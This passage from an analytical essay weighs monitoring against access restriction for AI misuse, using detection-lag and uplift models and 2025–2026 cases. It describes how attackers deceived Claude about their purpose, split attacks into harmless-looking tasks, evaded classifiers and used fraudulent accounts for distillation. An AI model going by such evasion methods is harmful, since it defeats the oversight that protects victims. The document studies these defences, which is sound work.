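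Sampling unflagged users is an impractical way to estimate the detection rate. After the first check in the illustration, only five misusers remain among about 990,000 unflagged users, so an auditor would have to investigate nearly 200,000 people to expect to find one. A more practical method is to plant test campaigns in real traffic and count how many the monitor catches. This measures only the kinds of misuse the testers think of, so it could overstate how well the monitor handles new kinds.

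*The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (2026) uses a careful version of this method to study customers who coordinate many accounts to copy a model from its answers. It adds such campaigns to a week of real chat conversations, treating each internet address as an account. The detector's threshold is set using earlier weeks, so the researchers can't adjust it after seeing the results. They run the detector on the same week with and without the campaign, and count a detection only if the alarm goes off with the campaign but not without it. Otherwise, a detector that went off every week would get a perfect score. A provider could run the same test on its own customers' traffic, with an auditor choosing the campaigns and not telling the monitoring team when they would appear.

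The auditor would also have to report what happened to cases that the system neither allowed nor blocked. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) examines a system that can refer traffic to a human reviewer. If referrals count as detections, the test run gives a detection rate of 94.77 per cent and a false-positive rate of 11.70 per cent; if they do not, the same run gives rates of 0.80 and 1.51 per cent. Neither pair of figures shows that the system sent 68.5 per cent of all traffic to a reviewer, which would make it unusable for most providers.

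A single average error rate can also hide which users are wrongly flagged most often. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a study of classifiers for Google's models, measures one false-positive rate on random traffic and another on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, and measures missed attacks separately. An auditor could similarly measure false positives for security testers and research chemists, whose rate may be many times the average.

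## Whether detection comes before the harm

How well monitoring can replace an access restriction depends on how long misuse goes undetected (the detection lag) compared with how long the harmful work takes. If a misuser needs an AI system for three months and the provider discovers the misuse after two weeks, closing the account can stop the project. If the misuser needs the system for only one afternoon, even a correct flag two weeks later comes too late to stop the work.

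### A simple timing model

This illustration uses invented figures. Suppose a harmful project takes T days of work with an AI system and does no harm until the misuser finishes it. Monitoring has a constant chance λ per day of finding the project and ending it for good. The probability that the project finishes undetected is

$$e^{-\lambda T}$$

Suppose another provider vets its users but doesn't monitor them. Its vetting lets through a share g of misusers, all of whom finish. Monitoring stops more misusers than vetting does if

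$$T > \frac{\ln(1/g)}{\lambda}$$

With λ = 0.1, monitoring takes ten days on average to find a project that keeps running. With g = 0.2, vetting lets through one misuser in five. At these rates, the two controls stop the same number of misusers when a project takes about 16 days.

| Length of project | Finish despite monitoring | Finish despite vetting | Finish despite both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 99.6% | 20% | 19.9% |
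| 2 days | 82% | 20% | 16% |
| 7 days | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| 16 days | 20% | 20% | 4% |
| 30 days | 5% | 20% | 1% |

The last column again makes the doubtful assumption that the two controls fail independently.

The break-even point depends more on the speed of detection than on the quality of the vetting. Halving the speed of monitoring moves the point from 16 days to 32, while halving the number of misusers who pass vetting moves it only to 23. False positives can also slow detection, because a correct flag may wait days for review behind hundreds of wrong ones.

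The chance of detection probably varies from day to day. A monitor that looks for patterns in a user's history has little data at first. If it could detect nothing in the first five days, the break-even point would be 21 days. A misuser can also work more slowly to attract less attention, but the project then takes longer, so working at half the pace helps only if it cuts the daily chance of detection by more than half.

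### Returning users, partial harm and lost use

A banned user may open another account and carry on. If each ban has a 50 per cent chance of ending the project, the effect is the same as halving λ, and the share of 30-day projects that finish rises from 5 to 22 per cent. If only one ban in ten ends the project, 74 per cent finish. Monitoring therefore works much better alongside identity checks at sign-up.

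Some misuse also does harm from the start. A fraudster who cheats one victim a day has cheated ten people by the time the provider discovers the scheme on the tenth day. If harm builds up evenly, the average share of it that occurs before monitoring ends the project is

$$\frac{1-e^{-\lambda T}}{\lambda T}$$

For a 30-day project this is 32 per cent, compared with 5 per cent when all the harm comes at the end. Monitoring then prevents more harm than the vetting only if projects last longer than about 50 days.

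Distillation, training one AI model on another's answers, is one such case. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026), Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026 to the Chinese company Alibaba. The exchanges came from more than 3,500 accounts that Anthropic called fraudulent, and peaked at nearly three million a day. If Anthropic's allegation is right, the copying was useful before it was complete, because each answer could serve as training data as soon as it arrived.

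The timing model leaves out the legitimate users whom vetting turns away. Suppose ten misusers each have a 14-day project. On average, vetting would let two finish and monitoring about two and a half. Few providers would turn away thousands of legitimate users to stop another half a project, unless each project could do enormous damage. If the projects took two days, vetting would stop about six more of the ten than monitoring would, which could justify turning away many more legitimate users. Counting lost legitimate use therefore moves the practical break-even project length below 16 days, although counting the staff time and loss of privacy that monitoring involves raises it again.

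### Whether anyone can undo the harm

Late detection still has some value if someone can repair the damage. Suppose monitoring eventually discovers every finished project, and discovery lets victims undo nine-tenths of the harm. Two-day projects would then cause only about 8 per cent of the harm they would cause with no controls, even though 82 per cent of them finish. That is better than the 20 per cent that remains if vetting lets one misuser in five through and nobody repairs anything. For short projects, reversibility can matter more than the speed of detection, which is why Povey's optimistic system ran only actions that it could reverse or compensate for.

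The same attack can do both reversible and irreversible harm. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian-speaking group, GTG-20006, that used Claude in attacks on more than 20 organisations, most of them in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. The group registered its own devices with victims' email systems to keep its access, and administrators can remove those devices once they learn about them. The group also stole more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa, and the people in those records can't easily change their names and dates of birth.

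The provider usually can't make the repair itself. It has to identify the victims and warn them, and they have to act. Michael Coates, a former head of security at Twitter, told a hearing of the U.S. House of Representatives in December 2025 that many organisations are slow to do so. Citing a Verizon report on data breaches, he said they took a median of 32 days to repair flaws in the devices that connect their networks to the internet, and fully repaired only about 54 per cent of them. Attackers can begin exploiting well-known flaws on a mass scale within a median of five days. A warning from an AI provider may get a faster response than a routine software update, but the delay after detection still gives the attacker more time.

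The case for restricting access is strongest when the harm is irreversible and the misuser can finish quickly. If the project takes months, monitoring may stop it before it does any harm, so even irreversible harm doesn't always require restricting access first. A long project can still justify using both controls if the harm would be catastrophic, because the 5 per cent of 30-day projects that get past monitoring may be too many.

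### Estimating how much effort misuse takes

The timing model takes the length of a project and the chance of detection as given. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes how a developer could measure the effort misuse takes and estimate the remaining risk. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a particular setting. The one in the paper is for an imaginary AI assistant that could help a novice cause large-scale harm if it had no safeguards.

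The imaginary developer uses both access restriction and monitoring. It verifies identities, trains the assistant to refuse harmful requests, and runs classifiers on requests and answers. It suspends and then bans users who keep making suspicious requests, and reports the worst cases to the authorities after a human reviews them. It also pays people to report jailbreaks, and every 24 hours it updates the assistant and classifiers to resist them.

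The developer then estimates the risk in four steps:

1. Experts write a set of harmful requests that represents what a misuser would need to ask.
2. A red team, paid to defeat the safeguards, tries to get the requests answered. The developer records how many each member gets answered and how long it takes. It scores each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as an answer from the assistant without safeguards).
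3. The developer adds time for bans. Red-team members keep their accounts, but whenever the system would have banned them, the developer adds the time it would take to get a new one. A separate team measures that time by trying to evade the identity checks.
4. The developer puts the results into an "uplift model", which compares the expected harm with the safeguarded assistant to the expected harm with no assistant.

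The uplift model calculates risk as

$$R = aD\int_0^\infty p(t)\,f(t)\,dt$$

Here *a* is the expected number of attempts a year and *D* is the average damage from a successful one. The function *f(t)* describes how long misusers are willing to spend on an attempt, and *p(t)* is the chance of success after spending time *t*. The developer calculates *R* once for a world without the assistant and once for a world with the safeguarded assistant, and the difference is the risk the assistant adds.

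Safeguards reduce that risk by increasing the time it takes to reach a given chance of success. In an invented example, a novice using the assistant without safeguards makes two requests a day and has a certain chance of success after 40 requests, or 20 days. If getting those requests past the safeguards takes another 60 days, the novice reaches the same chance after 80 days. A patient person could still succeed, but the safeguards prevent most of the harm if few novices would keep going that long.

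In the timing model, a longer project gives the monitor more chances to end it, while in the uplift model it makes people more likely to give up. The uplift model treats a ban as a delay, so its calculation already allows for banned users who return. In practice, the two effects of a longer project could add up.

The uplift model rests on six assumptions:

- Novices can succeed only if they spend at least two weeks on an attempt.
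- The number of attempts per year is fixed, and they are spread evenly over the year.
- Each attempt is independent of the others.
- The assistant affects risk only by changing how long an attempt takes.
- Safeguards don't change which requests novices make or their order, only the time they take.
- Novices want a fixed number of answers a day and gain nothing much from more.

Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that some of these assumptions are false, but argue that a developer can make all of them conservative, so that errors overstate the risk. Doing so takes expert judgement. For example, the third assumption would be wrong if one misuser published instructions that helped the next.

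The developer keeps testing after release, because many more people can then look for jailbreaks and share them. The red team searches the internet and black markets as a misuser would, and the developer updates its risk estimate. If the estimate is on track to exceed the acceptable limit, the developer has one month to improve the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restrict access.

Clymer and colleagues tested whether a one-month response is fast enough by simulating the sudden appearance of a universal jailbreak, a simple method that gets any question answered as if there were no safeguards. With their example settings, the risk took three months to exceed the limit because novices still needed time to finish their attempts, so the developer would have about two months to spare. The novices in the example have little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. Clymer and colleagues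 call the one-month response time arbitrary and describe the uplift model as a toy model with highly uncertain inputs.

The simulation also assumes that the jailbreak doesn't change how many people try or when. This seems optimistic, since news of a working jailbreak could attract people who would otherwise not have tried. If it did, the risk could reach the limit in less than three months. A provider that wants to rely on monitoring would need to test that assumption and practise its response to find out whether it can act within a month.

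Clymer and colleagues say this kind of case is hard to make when a few requests can cause significant harm, because the developer probably couldn't respond in time. They leave that problem for future work.

### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

A 2025 campaign is a real example of detection lag. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes attacks on roughly 30 organisations by a group the company calls GTG-1002, which it believes the Chinese state sponsored. The targets included technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group used Claude Code, a product that lets Claude write and run code.

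Human operators chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from looking for weaknesses to exploiting them. Claude did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. The operators told Claude they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. Their software also split each attack into small tasks that looked legitimate on their own.

| When | What happened |
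|---|---|
| Up to two weeks before detection | The group carries out its first confirmed offensive activity |
| Mid-September 2025 | An automated system raises an alert, and Anthropic's staff begin investigating |
| The next ten days | Anthropic bans accounts as it identifies them, notifies affected organisations and works with the authorities |
| By the end of the campaign | The group has broken into a handful of the targets and stolen data |
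| 13 November 2025 | Anthropic announces the campaign |

Up to about 24 days passed between the first confirmed attack and the end of Anthropic's response. Anthropic banned accounts as it found them, so some may have stayed active for part of the investigation.

Monitoring probably prevented further attacks, but detection came too late for the organisations already breached. Anthropic found evidence that GTG-1002 had given other teams lasting access to some victims' systems. Banning the group from Claude could not remove those teams, so the victims had to do that themselves once they had been warned.

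The campaign lasted weeks, but the individual attacks were much shorter. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude took one to four hours to find a weakness, exploit it and explore the system behind it, while the human operator spent two to ten minutes on the same work. In another, Claude took two to six hours to copy a database, create a hidden account for later use, and sort the stolen data by its intelligence value. Together, the two would take Claude at most ten hours.

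If a provider took 14 days on average to detect such activity, λ would be about 0.07 per day. A ten-hour intrusion would finish undetected about 97 per cent of the time. Monitoring would stop more campaigns than vetting that lets through one misuser in five only if the campaigns lasted more than about 23 days. These figures show only the rough scale of the problem, because a single case can't establish an average. That case may also make detection look faster than it usually is, because campaigns that no provider has detected have no published detection times.

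At the House hearing, Representative Seth Magaziner asked why Anthropic had taken about two weeks to detect the attack. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests its models for dangerous capabilities, answered that the group had hidden where its traffic came from, split the attack into harmless-looking parts, and deceived Claude about its purpose. According to CyberScoop, Anthropic officials had said they relied mostly on external monitoring of user behaviour. Anthropic's report attributes the eventual detection to the attack being sustained, so a group that attacked one target and stopped might have escaped notice.

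SANS, a cybersecurity training organisation, considered two weeks fast for such a complicated case but argued that the attack had moved much faster than the detection. It overstated the difference by describing thousands of requests per second. Anthropic reported thousands of requests at the peak, at several operations per second, which is still far too fast for a human reviewer to follow.

Vetting might have made the campaign harder, since the provider could have asked for proof that the operators worked for a security firm. A state-backed group may be able to supply convincing documents or steal someone else's account. But the group had to deceive Claude about who it was, and it needed only a few sentences to do so.

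#### Doubts about the report

Outsiders can't check most of this timeline. The Japanese website 誰が何をしたか覚えていよう (roughly, "let's remember who did what") summarises criticism reported by the security news site BleepingComputer. Researchers objected that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, which are technical traces, such as network addresses, that help other defenders look for the same attacker. They also objected that it hadn't published the group's prompts or logs, or explained why it blamed the Chinese state. Anthropic didn't answer BleepingComputer's request for technical information, and China's foreign ministry called the accusation groundless.

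Graham later gave Congress some reasons for the attribution. The operators worked Chinese business hours, with lunch breaks, and took Chinese national holidays off. They also used sophisticated infrastructure to hide their traffic and chose organisations like those that Chinese state groups were known to target. This evidence answers part of the criticism, but all of it comes from Anthropic. The "first confirmed" attack is also just the first that Anthropic could confirm, so the real detection lag may have been longer than two weeks.

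Anthropic also reported that most attempted intrusions failed and that Claude sometimes invented results, such as passwords that didn't work. The operators had to check its claims, which slowed them down. A more reliable model would remove some of that delay and leave the provider less time to respond.

### Attacks that take hours

Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 describes several attacks that took much less than two weeks. Anthropic suspects the criminals behind three of them of links to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding money not to publish it. At one software company, they went from first access to bulk theft within hours. In another attack, they went from one stolen developer credential to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours. In a third, they collected more than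 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work.

In one case, criminals stole an AI API key from a victim and used it for roughly three weeks to attack other organisations. If they could carry out each attack in three hours, a provider that identified the stolen key in two days would have been too late to protect the first victims but could have protected many of the later ones.

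Anthropic says it chose these cases because they were notable and new, so they don't show how long typical misuse takes. They are better documented than GTG-1002. Martin (2026) says in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations* that security experts largely applauded the report, which includes indicators of compromise, but that the report gives no broader figures on the scale of misuse Anthropic detects. Without such figures, outsiders can't calculate an average detection lag or tell whether it is falling.

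Attackers gain less from speed when monitoring is automated. An AI agent that does 30 days' work in two may send just as many requests as a slower attacker, and an automated classifier can examine all of them as they arrive, so the number of requests matters more than the number of days. The delay comes from steps that wait for people, such as investigating an alert and deciding whether to ban the account.

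A provider could avoid much of that delay by suspending flagged accounts automatically and investigating afterwards. This would stop more short attacks, but it would also interrupt many more legitimate users. A brief suspension may be acceptable for an account that suddenly starts copying databases from dozens of organisations, but it would be much harder to justify for every account that asks about software flaws.

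Automation can also give the provider information that victims lack. GTG-20006 had AI agents check whether security software recognised its malware and rewrite it until it escaped detection. Anthropic warned that attackers could, at least in theory, get around new detections faster than defenders could build them. But the group used Claude for the rewriting, so Anthropic had a chance to notice it even when the victims' security software could not recognise the new malware.

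### Harm from a single exchange

Some misusers need only one answer, such as working code for an attack they are ready to launch. A blocking classifier can stop them, but it has very few chances to do so. Suppose a skilled misuser can disguise harmful requests so that a classifier catches only 3 per cent of them, and the first catch ends the project. A misuser who needs 100 answers gets them all about 5 per cent of the time, while one who needs three succeeds 91 per cent of the time and one who needs a single answer 97 per cent.

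A weak classifier can therefore be enough to catch misuse that takes many requests, but nearly useless against misuse that takes only one or a few. To match vetting that lets through one misuser in five, a classifier would have to stop 80 per cent of single harmful requests at the first attempt and keep misusers from rewording the request and trying again. If it can't do both, and the answer could cause severe, irreversible harm, the provider has to restrict access to that capability beforehand.

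The harm doesn't always come soon after the user gets an answer, though. A novice who wants to build a weapon may still have to buy materials and learn to use them. Suppose someone uses the system for two days and then needs another 20 days to prepare. If the provider keeps examining the records and the daily chance of detection stays the same, the chance of discovering the project before the harm is 89 per cent, compared with 18 per cent in the first two days alone. But closing the account after those two days would achieve little. To prevent the harm, the provider would have to know who the user was or whom they planned to attack, and the police or the intended victim would have to act in time.

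## Whether access restrictions hold and whom they exclude

Restricting access to an AI system protects people only if it keeps out those who would misuse the system, and it does more harm the more defenders it also keeps out. In 2026, outsiders got past several of Anthropic's restrictions, and a US government order shut out people whom Anthropic had wanted to admit.

### Outsiders on a closed list

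On 7 April 2026 Anthropic said that only selected organisations would get Claude Mythos Preview. Two weeks later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had gained access on the day of the announcement and had used the model regularly since, though not for cybersecurity. Bloomberg's source was an unnamed person who, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026), supported the story with screenshots and a live demonstration.

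The group relied on a member who worked for a contractor and already had permission to use Anthropic's models. According to The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*, the group used Mythos Preview for harmless tasks such as building simple websites. Bloomberg's source said the group could also use other unreleased Anthropic models.

Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through an outside vendor's systems. A spokesperson quoted in TechRadar's *Mythos accessed by unauthorized users as Anthropic says 'We’re investigating'* said the company had no evidence that the access had spread beyond those systems. The spokesperson didn't say whether Anthropic's monitoring had noticed the group before Bloomberg did, and the wording of the statement suggests it hadn't.

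Public evidence suggests that access restriction and monitoring both failed for two weeks. Monitoring probably failed because Anthropic's classifiers for this model targeted dangerous cybersecurity work, and building a website doesn't resemble that. To notice these users, someone would have had to check who was logging in, from where and when, against the contractor's actual work.

Monitoring may still have limited what the group did. The AI Track's *Anthropic Investigates Unauthorized Access to Claude Mythos Preview*, a second-hand summary, says the members avoided hacking partly to escape detection. If so, they had the model but hesitated to use the capability that made it dangerous. A criminal gang or an intelligence service might have been less cautious.

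The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* attributes the breach to restricting access through vendors' environments instead of technical controls. The risk grows with the number of organisations given access, because each brings its own staff and contractors. Suppose each organisation has a 1 per cent chance per year of letting an outsider in, independently of the others. With 50 organisations, roughly the number in Project Glasswing in April, the chance that at least one does so in a year is about 40 per cent. With 200, roughly the number after the June expansion, it is about 87 per cent. To keep the combined chance below 10 per cent with 200 organisations, each would need a yearly chance of about 0.05 per cent.

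The 1 per cent figure is invented. An access list that leaks to a few hobbyists still keeps out nearly everyone else, though for the most dangerous capabilities one leak could be enough to cause serious harm.

### Fraudulent accounts and the ban on sales to China

Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. This restriction is much looser than a closed list because most people elsewhere can sign up. Anthropic says Chinese AI developers have evaded it on a large scale to collect Claude's answers for distillation.

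In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The companies used resellers that run large networks of accounts, one of which had more than 20,000 at once. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it.

Anthropic detected the campaigns that the regional ban had missed by monitoring use of its models. Many of the prompts, such as a request for careful data analysis, looked harmless individually, but variations of them arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. Anthropic attributed the campaigns to particular companies using network addresses, data about the requests and, in some cases, evidence from other companies that had seen the same activity. It traced some DeepSeek accounts to individual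 researchers.

Anthropic detected MiniMax's copying campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. Detection let Anthropic observe the copying closely but did not immediately stop it. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

Anthropic made a similar accusation against Alibaba in a letter to two US senators dated 10 June, according to Business Today's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of largest ever attempt to extract Claude AI capabilities*. Anthropic wrote that operators linked to Alibaba had used nearly 25,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude between 22 April and 5 June. According to Avcioglu (2026), in *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of illicitly accessing Claude AI model*, the operators were after capabilities such as software engineering and planning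 long tasks.

That averages about 26 exchanges per account per day, which an ordinary office worker could easily produce. A limit on each account's volume would therefore have done little unless it was low enough to hinder legitimate customers too. A provider has to link accounts to detect a campaign like this.

Anthropic later attributed 151 million exchanges from May to July to Alibaba, but it had counted at most 28.8 million of them in its June letter. Most of the other 122 million or so must have taken place either after Anthropic had identified the campaign, or earlier without Anthropic attributing them to Alibaba at the time. Neither possibility suggests that monitoring and bans had the copying under control.

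The companies accused in February also seem to have continued. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) reports Anthropic's later figures of more than 23 million exchanges for Moonshot between May and July, up from 3.4 million in the February disclosure, and 12.1 million for DeepSeek in 14 days of July, up from 150,000. Some of the increase may reflect better detection. Anthropic named seven Chinese laboratories in total. All of these are allegations by Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accuses.

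#### What reduced the copying

In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) gave early evidence that new methods had cut the data that distillers collected by about 90 to 99 per cent. The distillers particularly wanted the reasoning that Claude writes before it answers. CNN Chile's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de copiar su inteligencia artificial* reports that the amount they extracted fell by the same proportion after Anthropic introduced a classifier to protect this reasoning. Anthropic also banned tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours, and stopped new accounts from editing Claude's earlier context.

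The regional restriction failed to stop these campaigns. Monitoring detected them, but only blocking reduced the copying substantially. This fits the timing argument, because a copier who is banned within two hours can still collect useful answers until the ban, while a classifier can withhold the valuable part of an answer before the copier gets it.

The new safeguards also affected legitimate users. Anthropic's announcement, reported in The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*, put the false-positive rate below 0.1 per cent, which could still mean up to 1,000 wrongly blocked requests in every million legitimate ones. Some developers also had to update their software. Anthropic expects copiers to adapt, and said it hadn't yet seen a very sophisticated and persistent attempt to evade the new defences. Copiers also spread their traffic over cloud companies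 and other AI providers, where Anthropic can't measure all of it.

Stronger protection of one model can also lead misusers to switch to a weaker one. According to Anthropic, the Chinese developer Zhipu, also called Z.ai, first tried to copy the cyber capabilities of Claude Fable 5, one of Anthropic's most advanced models. When the safeguards made that harder, it switched to an older Claude model and to another company's model. The safeguards still had some value, since Zhipu had to use less capable models.

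### Stolen credentials

A thief who takes over an approved account also gets past verification. The API key that criminals stole and used for about three weeks belonged to a real customer, so checking the owner's identity wouldn't have exposed them. Anthropic says it disrupted the activity in every case described in its September 2026 report, which would mean that monitoring eventually worked after the access control had failed.

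Stronger account security can shorten this kind of misuse. If the stolen key had expired after seven days, as keys must under one tier of Anthropic's verification programme, the thieves would have lost access within a week unless they also stole the replacement.

Reseller networks use stolen payment details as well as false identities, according to CNN Chile. Paying for a new account with a stolen card differs from taking over an approved account, because the new account doesn't come with the approved one's permissions. A count of fraudulent accounts therefore doesn't show how often people take over verified accounts, and the published evidence on takeovers consists mostly of individual cases.

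Some evidence suggests that the most closely guarded models have been harder to misuse. The malicious operations in Anthropic's September report used its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, except for one distillation case that involved Fable or Mythos-class models. However, Fable was available for only part of the period covered, and the report describes only a selection of cases. The result also does not show whether vetting or blocking was responsible, since Anthropic restricted access to Mythos but sold Fable widely with strong safeguards.

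### The June 2026 restrictions

A blunt access restriction can exclude many legitimate users, as happened in June when the US government restricted two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Mythos 5 was the successor to Mythos Preview, and Fable 5 was the same model with more safeguards. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public days before the restriction.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
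| 2 June | President Trump issues an executive order on voluntary cooperation between AI developers and government over new models |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department bars foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 unless Anthropic gets a licence; Anthropic disables both models for everyone |
| 26 June | The department exempts some "trusted partners" from the licence requirement for Mythos 5; OpenAI limits GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 approved customers |
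| 30 June | The government lifts the restrictions; Fable 5 returns to the public, while Mythos 5 stays with approved US organisations |
| September | ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, is testing Mythos 5 |

The order covered foreigners anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic said it couldn't block only foreign users at such short notice. As a result, the order also cut off American hospitals, banks and software companies.

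#### The government's reasons

*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, sets out the two legal grounds for the order. One is a 2018 law that lets the Commerce Department impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a rule that lets it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk of an item reaching military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. According to public reporting cited by Mayer Brown, the order followed a US company's warning that researchers had bypassed the safeguards in a way that would let users find unknown flaws and write working attacks.

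Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) disputes that the risk justified a shutdown. The company said the government's letter gave no details of the threat, and that officials had given Anthropic only verbal evidence of a narrow way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic had reviewed a demonstration that found a few minor, already known flaws, and said other public models could find them too.

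Anthropic also defended monitoring as part of the answer. It thought no provider could yet make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks. It had therefore tried to make jailbreaks narrow or expensive, and to find and stop successful ones quickly. It kept Fable customers' data for 30 days to help with this. The company accepted that government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts.

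Alex Stamos, a Stanford cybersecurity expert and former head of security at Facebook, said that "pretty much nobody in the cybersecurity industry" believed the order had a factual basis. He had reviewed an analysis of the Fable research by Amazon, Anthropic's main cloud backer, and found no risks beyond those that other public models, including Chinese ones, also pose. His remarks appear in the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*.

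The government's case is stronger on the general danger than on this particular jailbreak. Mayer Brown says the concern about foreign military intelligence has a factual basis, given what the models can reportedly do. Anthropic thought someone would probably find a universal jailbreak eventually. If officials had believed this jailbreak was universal, they would have found it hard to defend waiting for monitoring to catch the first attacks. But the public evidence points to a narrow jailbreak, and the government hasn't published evidence that would show otherwise.

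Even if the threat was real, the restriction was poorly targeted. In Anderljung and Hazell's equation, a shutdown that excludes everyone has a targetedness ratio of 1, since it affects legitimate users and misusers equally. It does more good than harm only if the harm from misuse would have exceeded the benefit from legitimate use. Excluding only foreigners would have spared more legitimate users, but nationality is weak evidence of whether someone intends to attack a hospital.

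The legal basis was also new. The Commerce Department had advised that using software remotely in the cloud is not an export, and Congress was considering a bill to extend the department's authority to remote access. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its powers.

#### Who lost access and for how long

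Fable 5 was offline for 18 days. The exemption of 26 June restored only Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, for a small group of critical-infrastructure organisations. Fable 5, which Anthropic had designed for the public, stayed offline. This makes sense if the government trusted those organisations more than it trusted Fable 5's safeguards, but it left smaller defenders without either model.

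Some organisations had never lost access. *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) lists the industrial-security firm Dragos and the network company Cisco among those that kept the older Mythos Preview. Access depended on which version an organisation was using and how the order applied to it, and neither is a good measure of how much the organisation needed the model or how safely it would use it.

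Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported on 1 June that Anthropic had decided to admit ENISA to Project Glasswing. Some reports treated this as access already granted, but ENISA hadn't started using the model when the order came. By 25 June, EU officials were negotiating with the White House over access to an American company's product, according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026).

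According to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*, ENISA got Mythos 5 about three months after Anthropic offered it. The order caused some of the delay, but the two sides also spent months negotiating the nature and scope of the access. ENISA still didn't have the newer Mythos 5.1. According to an insider, neither did the UK's AI Security Institute, which was one of the first bodies outside the US to test the original model. The European Commission is now working with ENISA on a plan for structured access to advanced models, including a secure testing platform due by the end of 2026.

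OpenAI voluntarily restricted access to GPT-5.6 Sol at the administration's request. The company said Sol was better at helping people find and repair flaws than at carrying out attacks, and that it didn't cross the company's risk threshold. OpenAI accepted a limited release because of uncertainty about how people might combine the model with other tools, but it objected to making government approval of customers the normal procedure. It expected a wider release within weeks, and by August its approved Daybreak users had access to Sol with fewer filters.

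A government list can be harder to get onto than a company's. Anthropic and OpenAI publish their application requirements, but The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* describes uncertainty about how companies join the government's "trusted partner" programme, which gives companies access to advanced models before the public gets it. Defenders who don't know the criteria can't correct whatever is keeping them out.

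### Open-weight models and the time both controls can buy

Once someone releases an open-weight model with the same dangerous capability as a closed model, restricting or monitoring the closed model no longer keeps that capability from anyone who can run the open one. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) points out that a developer can't withdraw an open-weight model, ban its users or monitor private copies. The developer can train the model to refuse requests, but users can often reverse that training. Both controls can therefore contain a capability only until open models catch up.

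| Estimate | What it measures | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General capability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber capability | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber capability | 6 to 7 months |

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares open-weight and closed models on cyber tasks. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw or breaking a code. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that Zhipu released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. AISI also tested models on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which it estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older.

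AISI treats the simulated attacks as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. They also lack active defenders, so success in them doesn't show that a model could break into a well-defended company. But AISI probably underestimated the open models slightly, because it didn't try to get the best possible performance from them. It had measured a lag of six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025, so by its measure the lag has shrunk.

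The October estimate in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put Zhipu's newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on an index of cyber capability, near the top of AISI's range. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the lag in general capability had widened slightly since October 2025. The different trends don't necessarily conflict, because AISI and Epoch used different tests and models. Interconnects AI criticises Epoch's index and a US government one for testing models in simple standard setups, without the software they would normally work with.

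An average lag may not apply to an unusually large advance. If open models took four to seven months to match Mythos Preview, they would do so between early August and early November 2026, but AISI warns that it can't predict from its estimate whether they will match the jump made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Moonshot's Kimi K3 became the strongest open-weight model on cyber tasks in the summer, yet The Decoder reports that it was far behind the leading US models at developing exploits. Its safeguards didn't stop it from helping with exploit development.

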